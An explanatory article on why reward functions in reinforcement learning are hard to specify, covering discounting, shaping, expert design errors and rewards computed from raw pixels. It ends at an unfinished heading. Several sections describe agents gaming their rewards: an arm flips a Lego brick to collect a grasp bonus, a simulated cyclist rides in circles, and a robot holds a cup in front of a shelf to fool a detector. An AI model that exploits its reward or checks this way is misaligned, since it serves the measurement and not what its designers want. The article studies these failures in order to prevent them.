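# Why reward functions are hard to write: raw pixels and behaviour that unfolds over time

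## What a reward function is and what its author must supply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a real kitchen, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The reward function is the rule that computes each reward, and in most applications a person has to write it.

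This arrangement is appealing because the person writing the reward function need not know how to do the task. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that they only have to be able to rate solutions, which is why a program could learn to play Go better than any human. But the reward is also the learning algorithm's main source of information about what that person wants, so a mistake in the reward becomes a mistake in what the agent learns to do.

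Such mistakes are hard to avoid for two reasons. The function may have to work on raw data, such as the pixels of a camera image, in which the things the author cares about aren't labelled. It also usually scores one step at a time, while much of what people want depends on a whole sequence of actions.

### States, policies and returns

At every step the agent is in some state, a full description of its situation at that moment, sufficient to predict what follows. It takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, and the sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory. Training maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much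 less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, gives an example with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, if it arrives after 15 steps, and about 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent therefore does better by reaching its goal sooner, even though the reward itself does not depend on speed.

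The choice of γ is part of the specification, and it can be wrong even when the rewards are right. Murphy describes a corridor of cells with a reward of 1 only at one end. With γ = 0, the agent has a reason to move towards the goal only from the cell next to it, where the reward is immediate. With γ = 1, a step in the wrong direction from the middle of the corridor doesn't reduce the total reward, since the agent can always come back and collect it later. With γ = 0.9, a step from the middle cell is worth 0.9 towards the goal and 0.73 away from it, so the agent takes the shortest route. As a rule of thumb, an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is two seconds for γ = 0.95 at ten steps a second. A chore that takes a minute and is rewarded only at the end would then be worth, at the start, less than a trillionth of its nominal reward.

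The standard reward function, R(s, a, s′), takes the current state s, the action a and the next state s′, and returns a number. It is called a Markov reward because it depends only on the current step. A reward that also depends on earlier steps in the run is non-Markovian.

Convenience is one reason for the standard. A Markov reward is a short piece of code that runs at each step and stores nothing. The weightier reason is that the main learning algorithms rely on it. Many of them rest on Bellman's equation, which defines the value of a state, meaning the best return the agent can expect from there on:

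V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) ]

In words, a state's value is the best available combination of immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes next. (Here R(s, a) is R(s, a, s′) averaged over the possible next states.) The equation lets an algorithm learn about long runs from single steps, and it holds because the state contains everything about the past that still matters. If the reward could depend on what the agent did an hour ago, a state would no longer have a single value, but one for each history leading up to it. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. With only ten possible states at each step, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty states. They add that a one-step reward matches how economists and biologists already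 use the term, for the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of buying a solar panel. Much of the field goes further and assumes that maximising summed reward can capture any goal, an assumption known as the reward hypothesis.

### State and observation

The notation R(s, a, s′) assumes that the reward function receives the state, which a simulator can usually provide. Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place* documents a widely used simulated task in which a robot arm moves a block to a target position. At every step the simulator supplies 25 numbers with fixed meanings, including the block's height, rotation and speed, and the displacement of the right finger's joint. It supplies the target's coordinates separately. The author can then write a reward in one line, using the distance between the block and its target.

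A robot in a real kitchen has a camera, which delivers an observation. An ordinary colour image, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, is an array of 921,600 brightness values, none of which is the height of the block. A person or a program has to infer the height from the pattern of values, and the inference can fail when the light changes. The image may also omit part of the state, for instance when the gripper hides the block.

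*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also reports from practice that a reward can be simple to program from a simulator's true state but is significantly harder to obtain when the robot must compute it from its own sensor readings. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, point out that a hand-written reward undermines part of the appeal of modern reinforcement learning, which is that a policy can learn straight from camera images without a hand-built vision system. Something has to recognise whether the robot has succeeded, and that requires either such a vision system or extra sensors installed in the room for that purpose alone.

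Training in simulation partly avoids this problem, because the reward function can read the simulator's true variables while the policy sees only images. This works only while the task is in a simulator that has a variable for whatever the author cares about. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (2019) notes more generally that reward functions are readily applicable only where the state consists of features a human can understand, or where a programmer can easily express the goal in code.

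### Two jobs for one number

Designers use the reward both to define the task and to guide learning by leaving what Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs" for the agent to follow. Roy argues that these aims often conflict, and the conflict is clearest in the choice between a sparse and a dense reward.

A sparse reward changes only when the agent succeeds, whereas a dense reward tracks its progress at every step. In the sparse version of the block-moving task, the reward is 0 when the block is within 5 centimetres of its target and −1 otherwise. In the dense version, the reward is minus the block's distance from the target in metres. If the arm carries the block from 30 centimetres away to 20, the dense reward rises from −0.30 to −0.20, but the sparse reward stays at −1.

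The sparse version defines the task well but gives the agent little to learn from. A run lasts 50 steps by default, so every run in which the block never reaches the target adds up to −50 before discounting, whether the arm nearly managed it or never touched the block. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) makes the general point that all unsuccessful trajectories have the same sum of rewards, so the agent has nothing to guide its search until it first succeeds, and even then it must work out which of its actions contributed to the success.

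How much a sparse reward hinders learning depends on how often the agent succeeds by luck. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), video-generating models received a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle and 0 for anything else. On mazes, a thousand training steps raised the success rate from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent. On a harder puzzle called FlowFree, the rate only went from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent. In other cases a sparse reward only slows learning. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With a reward of −1 per step and +100 on arrival, it learned more slowly than with a dense reward but reached the same performance by the end.

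These results fit the argument in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) that low reward density alone is not a reliable sign of a difficult task. The paper measures density as the share of all possible transitions whose reward is above the usual base amount. FlowFree and the crystal both had sparse rewards, but the FlowFree model had too few early successes to learn from.

The usual fix is a denser reward, which requires the author to supply more. *RDA* (2026) describes the expert-written rewards that come with two common robotics benchmarks. In one benchmark, the rewards typically combine distance terms with a bonus for success. In the other, they include terms for tracking an object, keeping balance and getting near the goal. The author must supply a variable to compute each term from and weight the terms against each other. Denser rewards also require more from the author outside robotics.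 *T1* (2026) studies agents that carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. An all-or-nothing reward gave zero to every attempt that met only some of the requirements, so *T1* instead rewarded the number of separate checks an attempt passed. This was possible only because the designers had already written many checks into each task, and another data set had too few for the method.

Reward shaping is extra reward that an author adds to guide learning, and the danger is that the agent maximises this extra reward and neglects the task. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it, back off and touch it again, without trying to win. A known safeguard is to assign each state a score Φ(s), the potential, for how promising it looks, and to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. Moving to a better state then adds a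 bonus, and moving back removes it. Over a whole trajectory, the middle terms of the discounted bonuses cancel, leaving a total that depends on the starting state and not on the policy (given a potential of zero at the end of the run). The best policy under the original reward is therefore still the best. However, shaping of this kind does not correct an original reward that defines the wrong task, and computing Φ requires the same named variables as before.

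### One cup, two difficulties

Suppose the task is "put the cup on the shelf". In a simulator, the author only has to compare the cup's coordinates with the shelf's. With a camera, the reward function needs a cup detector, a shelf detector and a way to distinguish a cup standing on the shelf from one the gripper is holding in front of it. Building these may take a lot of work, but success can still be determined from a single moment, so a Markov reward is enough if the detectors are good.

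Even perfect detectors are not enough for the instruction "Wash the cup before putting it away." When the robot puts the cup on the shelf, the current step contains a cup, a shelf and an arm letting go, but it doesn't show whether the robot washed the cup ten minutes earlier. Checking that the cup is clean tests a different instruction, because a robot that shelved an already clean cup without washing it would pass. Giving one point for washing and one for shelving doesn't work either. Without discounting, a robot that shelves the cup first and then takes it down to wash it gets the same two points as one that follows the instruction, and a robot that washes the cup repeatedly gets more.

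To reward washing the cup before shelving it, the author must supply a memory as well as a detector, because the washing has to be recorded at the sink and the record kept until the cup reaches the shelf. Adding a variable "washed" to the state makes the reward Markov again, but someone then has to write the rules that switch the variable on when the cup is washed and off when it gets dirty.

The two needs often occur together. Murphy's example is an agent in the video game Minecraft that is told to shear a sheep for its wool. The reward function has no access to the game's underlying state, and even with access, a single state or transition may not be enough to tell whether the agent has sheared the sheep.

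Games usually come with a score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that real tasks, from answering emails to running a business, have no score, and that the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. Four terms describe what can happen next, and all refer to the true objective, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down.

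- A **proxy reward** is the reward that someone actually writes, or that a model learns, to stand in for the true objective.
- **Reward misspecification** is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true objective.
- **Reward hacking** is gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that harm it.
- **Outer alignment** is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the designer wants.

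In the kitchen, the proxy might be one point whenever the detector reports a cup on the shelf. This proxy is misspecified if the detector also fires for a cup held up in front of the shelf, and a robot that learns to stand there holding the cup is hacking it. Roy suggests that authors miss such cases because they write the function with particular scenes in mind, and an agent exploring a large environment will inevitably end up in others.

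## Why experts get rewards wrong even with good state variables

A reward can be wrong even when its author has exact state variables and the task requires no memory. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward that depends on only two facts, both available to the program at every step. Sixteen of them wrote a reward that failed to describe the task, mainly because they scored each situation by how good it looked, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time.

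### Four numbers for a hungry agent

The Hungry Thirsty task takes place on a small grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true objective is to be fed for as many steps as possible. The person writing the reward chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

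An easy and correct reward function gives 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. This is the true objective, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 per cent of the participants added shaping. They had some reason to, because participants with the ten best agents by cumulative performance received a $10 bonus, and faster learning might help.

The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. A person counted as an expert if they had research experience with reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and thought aloud while working.

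Booth and colleagues then used a planning method to compute a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward, so that a bad result couldn't be due to poor learning. They compared each policy with the best policy for the true objective in every layout of food and water. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83 per cent) led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

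One participant, P25, reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty is worst. The resulting reward follows that ranking:

| Agent's condition | P25's reward | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 | 1 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1.0 | 1 |

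The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever. Simplified arithmetic shows why. Suppose that drinking at every step prevents thirst, and ignore discounting. Staying at the water then earns 0.3 per step. Now suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. Assume, in favour of eating, that the agent never gets thirsty on the way and gets thirsty only on the tenth bite, which is the average.

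| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eat as thirst sets in | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

The trip earns about 0.09 per step, less than a third of what the agent gets by waiting. The true figure is even lower, because the agent has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching the food before it becomes thirsty. The result does not depend on the assumption about drinking, since waiting would still earn 0.17 if the agent were thirsty in one step out of ten even at the water.

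With the food only three steps away, an uninterrupted trip earns about 0.40 per step, which is more than waiting earns. Including trips cut short by thirst lowers the figure to 0.32. Waiting earns the same in every layout, but a longer walk back lowers what a trip earns per step. Someone who writes a reward with nearby food in mind can therefore miss the problem, and the number of participants whose rewards worked only in the easier layouts suggests that several did. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its author wants rather than as the definition of it.

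P25's ranking of the four conditions is reasonable, but a ranking doesn't determine how large the gaps should be, and what the agent does over 200 steps depends on those gaps. An earlier search for good rewards in a version of this task without a time limit found −0.05, −0.01, 1.0 and 0.5, in the order of the table. These values also penalize a hungry agent more when it is thirsty, but only by 0.04, compared with 1.3 in P25's reward. By the same arithmetic as before, the nine-step trip now earns 0.17 per step and waiting loses 0.01.

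Most participants (83 per cent) described ranking the conditions much as P25 did. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up. One of them, P23, pointed out that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water collecting that reward instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for P23 gives 0.5 for exactly that condition, and the best policy under it in the hardest layout is to stay hungry but not thirsty.

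### A crash worth more than staying parked

Published research contains similar mistakes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details, and developed eight "sanity checks" that anyone can apply to a reward function before or after training.

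One check compares two trajectories that people can easily rank. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Nine of the ten papers included enough information to estimate both returns, and in seven of those, the crash had the higher return.

The reward that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how experts can get a reward wrong. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car is entirely outside its lane and, according to Knox and colleagues, only 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 kilometres per hour, then leaves its lane and crashes halfway gets 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points. A parked car gets 0, and a car that arrives safely gets 1,003.

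A car trained on this reward would not try to crash, since arriving earns twice as much. But the reward would not discourage it from taking a drive likely to end in a collision. The figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths and leave out discounting, and one of the seven rewards comes from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. However, no plausible change to those assumptions would eliminate the 501-point gap.

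The other two rewards put the crash below staying parked, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. Imagine a gamble in which the car arrives safely with probability p and crashes halfway otherwise. The indifference point is the value of p at which the gamble and staying parked have the same expected return:

p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked)

One of the two rewards was for crossing a road junction. It gave −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for arriving, −10.1 for crashing and −1 for standing still until time runs out. Driving and standing still therefore have the same expected return when the probability of crossing safely is 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or 0.83, which is about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing covers some 20 metres, so any car that drove more than about 110 metres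 per crash would score better by driving than by standing still. For the other reward, the threshold was about one kilometre per crash. Even a car that crashed once per kilometre would crash some 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, by the paper's rough estimate.

There is a practical argument for such lenient penalties. Early in training the car drives badly, so if the crash penalty is too large, the car may earn more reward by staying still than by driving. If the algorithm learns to keep it still, the car gets no practice and never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that the definition of the task should not depend on how well the current policy drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or writing down the reward with the proper crash penalty but training with a smaller one that rises to its full value as the car improves.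 The proposal is sensible, but they left it to future work to show that cars can learn to drive this way.

Sums also hide differences between whole trips. Knox and colleagues' first attempt at a progress term was the fraction of the route covered. Under this term, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

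Other checks need less calculation. If a trained car keeps doing something undesirable, the designer should check whether that behaviour increases its reward. The designer should also look for outcomes that the reward omits, such as passenger comfort, and outcomes that it counts twice, such as damage to the car when there is both a collision penalty and a repair bill. An incomplete description of the problem is another warning sign. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a run.

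### Shaping without loops

Many of the flaws came from reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers, which rewarded cars for habits like keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none separated the shaping from the reward that defined the task or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

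The classic example of unsafe shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to keep its balance and travel to a goal. According to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The rider learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. On each lap it collected a reward while it faced the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

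In Klassen's numerical example, an agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. The agent now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it can gain 1 point every two steps by alternating between them. Without discounting or a time limit, it can eventually collect more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

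Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can avoid such loops by rewarding changes in a state's potential Φ, a method known as potential-based shaping. The reward added at each step is:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

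With a potential of zero at the end of the run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy and so leaves the best one unchanged. (In an endless run with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing.)

In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step forward. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4, so going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before shaping. Likewise, if the bicycle's designer used minus the distance to the goal as the potential and set γ to 1, the total shaping reward for each lap would be zero.

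Ng and colleagues also proved that any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the whole reward can lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as using the potential to set the agent's initial estimates of value, which experience can then correct.

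Potential-based shaping would also have repaired P25's reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains that direct shaping rewards the level of the potential at each moment, whereas potential-based shaping rewards improvement. If P25 had kept the true objective and added a potential of 0.3 for not being thirsty, then with γ = 1, quenching a thirst would have added 0.3 to the reward, becoming thirsty would have subtracted 0.3, and standing at the water without being thirsty would have added nothing. The study's four-number format did not allow this, because it could reward only being in a condition, not changing from one to another. Participants who wanted to shape the reward therefore had to use direct shaping, which is risky.

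### Exact coordinates, wrong point on the brick

An expert can also measure the wrong thing exactly. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The simulator supplied the position and orientation of both bricks, so no image recognition was needed. A reward for stacking alone taught the arm nothing about the full task, so they added rewards for intermediate stages, giving 0.125 for having the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for completing the stack.

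To detect a grasp, the program checked whether the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which should be possible only if the arm is holding it. But in one version, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. DeepMind's blog post retelling the story (2020) describes the reward as depending on the height of the brick's bottom face. Krakovna later clarified in *Specification gaming* that it was a fixed bonus for having that face more than 3 centimetres up, which the arm could easily get by turning the brick upside down.

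Measuring from a better point would fix this fault, but a full description of a stacked brick needs several conditions, and it is easy to leave one out. Krakovna's post suggests requiring the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

Popov and colleagues also saw failures unrelated to measurement. Some rewards for reaching and grasping led to grips that were unsuitable for stacking. In another case, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Stacking was worth far more in the long run. They report returns of over 100 for runs of 150 steps, which imply that the arm earned its 1 point at every step the bricks stayed stacked. The best policy under this reward was to stack the bricks, but the arm did not learn to get past the temporary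 drop in reward that came first.

Popov and colleagues got their best results by starting each run at a random point in a successful attempt by an arm they had already trained, so the agent often began close to a finished stack. It then learned the full task from the simple reward for stacking, with about a tenth of the experience that the staged rewards required. This lends some support to Knox and colleagues' claim that a designer can make learning easier without changing the reward. The drawback is that a person or an earlier program must already be able to do the task.

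### Tuning by trial and error

Most people write a reward, train an agent, see what it does wrong and adjust the numbers. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same. Language models can now do much of this tuning automatically.

Trial and error catches the most obvious mistakes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. But it also fits the reward to the algorithm and settings the author is using. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical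 order and 0 means no relation, so it was almost impossible to predict how well a reward would work in one setting from how well it worked in the other.

The participants in the study ran into the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one of these algorithms kept the agent fed for an average of 28 steps per run during training with a reward that P20 abandoned, but for only 0.2 steps with P20's final choice. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, but the test does not show that the final reward was better with the participant's own algorithm, so some participants may just have chosen badly.

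Overfitting also distorts research, since a comparison between two algorithms favours the one the author tuned the reward for. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and another to help a particular algorithm learn it. Knox and colleagues similarly accept trial and error for rewards openly meant as shaping. They also accept it when the designer learns something new about what the task requires by watching the agent, provided the designer changes the reward only to reflect what they learned.

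Better feedback during tuning seems to help. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 saw pairs of video clips, an expert's choice of the better landing in each pair, and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw a single score for how well the returns agreed with the expert's choices. Agents trained on these six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, against 20 per cent for the other five.

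The groups were very small, and results varied widely within them. For the group of five, the average and its standard error were both 0.20, as they would be if one reward worked and four were useless. Those five people had each adjusted their weights about 50 times. They could see the return of every clip, and all eight variables they needed were already written.

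## Writing a reward over raw pixels

In Hungry Thirsty and the Lego task, reward designers could use named variables, such as whether the agent was thirsty or how high the brick was. A camera supplies only brightness values, so a designer first has to work out which arrays of numbers show the thing they want.

A reward function might have to detect whether a red block is on a blue block from a greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels, a common size in this research. The frame consists of 7,056 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible frames has 16,993 digits. Most of them look like static, but the frames that show the red block on the blue one are still far too many to list. If each pixel in just one of those frames can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are more than 10³³⁶⁶ variants, and a person couldn't tell them apart. Moving the stack, turning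 it or switching on a lamp produces another frame with about as many variants.

A single pixel gives almost no information about the fact the reward depends on. A value of 90 in the middle of the frame could come from a block, the table or a shadow. Raw pixels lack the intermediate concepts needed to describe that fact: edges, surfaces, objects, and one object resting on another. Singh and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that does so. A neural network trained to score images is also a formula over pixel values, but training sets its many parameters, which nobody could write by hand.

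### Four attempts at the block reward

Greyscale causes trouble at once. The usual conversion turns pure blue into a grey of 29, and it turns a dark red into the same grey. So let the program have the colour image, which has three numbers per pixel (R, G and B, for red, green and blue) and 21,168 in all. Suppose each block is about ten pixels wide. The author might begin by counting colours:

```
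red  = pixels with R > 150, G < 80, B < 80
blue = pixels with B > 150, R < 80, G < 80
reward = 1 if count(red) > 80 and count(blue) > 80, else 0
```

This pixel count gives a reward of 1 even when the blocks are side by side on the table, because it doesn't record where the pixels are. It also depends on the light. A red pixel of (200, 40, 40) becomes (100, 20, 20) when the light halves, and no longer counts as red. Testing whether red makes up more than 60 per cent of the pixel's total solves that, since the share is 71 per cent in both cases. But in bluer light the same pixel might be (120, 40, 60), with a red share of 55 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 50 per cent would count this pixel as red, but also a brown tabletop of (150, 90, 50).

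The second attempt looks in fixed places:

```
reward = 1 if pixel(row 40, column 42) is red
          and pixel(row 50, column 42) is blue, else 0
```

This can work if the stack always stands in the same spot and nobody touches the camera. If either moves sideways by six pixels, both tests miss. The author can fix this by comparing the blocks' positions with each other:

```
reward = 1 if the lowest red row is within 2 rows of the highest blue row
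          and the red and blue columns overlap, else 0
```

The stack can now stand anywhere, but the test makes new errors. A camera that looks down at an angle shows distant things higher in the frame, so a red block on the table just behind the blue one passes. A red mug on a blue book also passes. A correct stack fails if the gripper's finger covers the line where the blocks meet.

The fourth attempt is template matching. The author stores a small picture of a correct stack, and the program slides it across the frame to find the best match:

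```
score  = highest correlation between the template and any part of the frame
reward = 1 if score > 0.9, else 0
```

Matching a template by correlation still works if the stack changes position or the brightness changes evenly, but not if the stack is turned or further away. Covering nine rotations, five distances and five camera heights takes 225 templates, or 2,025 if the upper block can also sit at nine different angles to the lower one. None of these templates shows a gripper partly hiding the stack. A threshold low enough to accept a half-hidden stack is likely to accept some near misses too.

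### Getting the answer from somewhere else

Programmers usually avoid computing a reward from pixels by getting the information they need from another source. In a game, they can read it from the software. *GTAGym* (2026), which trains agents inside a big-budget video game, gives a reward of 1 or 0.9 for a successful walk to a destination and at most 0.3 for an unsuccessful one, depending on how much of the distance the agent covered. The software measures that distance on a one-metre grid of places where a character can walk, and no such grid exists for a real street.

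In a laboratory, researchers can add sensors. Singh and colleagues list thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion-capture systems for tracking objects and accelerometers for detecting whether a door is open. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes a motion-capture device that measured how fast a four-legged robot walked, and a grasping system that combined gripper readings with a comparison of images with and without the grasp. But each new task needs its own equipment, and a robot that learns this way can't keep learning in a home that lacks it.

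An easier option is to arrange the scene so that a crude pixel test works. *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did this with real robot arms. For a drawer-opening task, the researchers stuck a red patch on the side of the drawer and installed a second camera that could see the patch only when the drawer was open. For a task that involved hanging a cloth on a hook, they made the cloth the only red object in the scene. An attempt counted as a success when the gripper was wide open, the red pixels had stopped moving and the highest of them was above a set height. The open gripper rules out an arm still holding the cloth up, and the stillness rules out a falling cloth.

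The robots learned from the sparse reward these tests gave, along with 30 human demonstrations of each task. In 20 trials per task after training, they opened the drawer 95 per cent of the time and hung the cloth 85 per cent of the time. A policy that only imitated the demonstrations hung the cloth 65 per cent of the time. But the researchers controlled everything in view and reset the scene by hand between attempts. In an ordinary room, a red jumper on a high shelf could pass the cloth test whenever the gripper was open.

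*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as an example of the fragile heuristics that robot rewards often depend on. *RoboReward* (2026) says that rewards for real robots usually come from laborious human labelling or brittle hand-written objectives, and *Beyond Pixels* (2026) considers hand-written rewards impractical to scale because real scenes vary so much. All three papers propose replacements, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of the old method. Still, the cloth test supports their criticism, because it shows how much the reward's accuracy depended on the room.

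### Distance to a goal image

Another approach is to give the program a picture of the finished task and reward the agent for making the camera image look like it. It is difficult to measure how alike two images are, even though using a picture seems to remove the need to describe anything.

The obvious measure of how close a camera image is to a goal image is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Suppose the goal image is a greyscale frame of the finished stack, with 7,056 pixels. If the robot builds the stack correctly but the room gets darker, so that every pixel drops by 10, the distance is 10 × √7,056 = 840. If the light stays the same but the robot puts the red block on the table beside the blue one, about 100 pixels change where the block should be and another 100 where it is. If each of these changes by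 50, the distance is 50 × √200, or about 707, so the failed attempt is closer to the goal image than the successful one.

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) rejects pixel distance because similar arrangements of the world can produce very different images. Even when the light never changes, the distance may give the agent little guidance. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) tracked it during a run of a simple navigation task in which the agent reached its goal after four seconds. The pixel distance stayed at the same noisy level until the agent was close to the goal. Even at the goal it didn't fall to zero, because the images never matched exactly.

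Pixel distance works in some controlled settings. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), an agent had to arrange a rope of pearls into a given shape. Pixel distance was a reasonably good measure for this task, with a median final error of 0.54, although a classifier that inferred the goal from five example images halved the error to 0.27. Pixel distance was not a good measure with real images of unfamiliar objects.

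Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016), in *Perceptual Reward Functions*, compared edges instead of raw pixels. Their program crops both images to the relevant region, scales them to the same size, divides them into cells and records the directions of the edges in each cell. The reward is

F = 1 / e^D

where D is the Euclidean distance between the two edge descriptions. Identical descriptions give a reward of 1, a distance of 1 gives 0.37 and a distance of 3 gives 0.05. Because the descriptions leave out colour and texture, the method can compare images from different sources, but it would have trouble telling a red block on a blue one from a blue block on a red one.

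Edwards and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games. In Breakout, the player clears a wall of bricks by bouncing a ball off a paddle, so the goal image was a plain black screen. In Flappy Bird, the goal image showed the bird between two pipes, and they made it by dragging the bird into place in a paint program. In both games the agent outscored one that learned from a reward based on the game's internal variables. The Breakout comparison is weak, though, since the other agent did well at first and then got worse, probably because its learning rate needed tuning.

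Games also suit the method unusually well because the view is flat and the light never changes. And since the reward is always positive and losing ends the run, even a poor measure of similarity encourages the agent to stay alive. Edwards and colleagues recognised this and checked that the frames with the highest and lowest rewards made sense. They also noted that an agent might avoid finishing a task, because it keeps collecting rewards even when it performs badly. Without discounting, an agent that stays at a distance of 1 for 100 steps collects about 37 points, while one that reaches the goal immediately and ends the run gets 1.

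Outside a game, someone has to produce the goal image, ideally in the same room and from the same camera position. A robot that works in many homes would need a new image for each home and each task. Some tasks have no single goal image, because many results would be equally good.

### The BASALT competition

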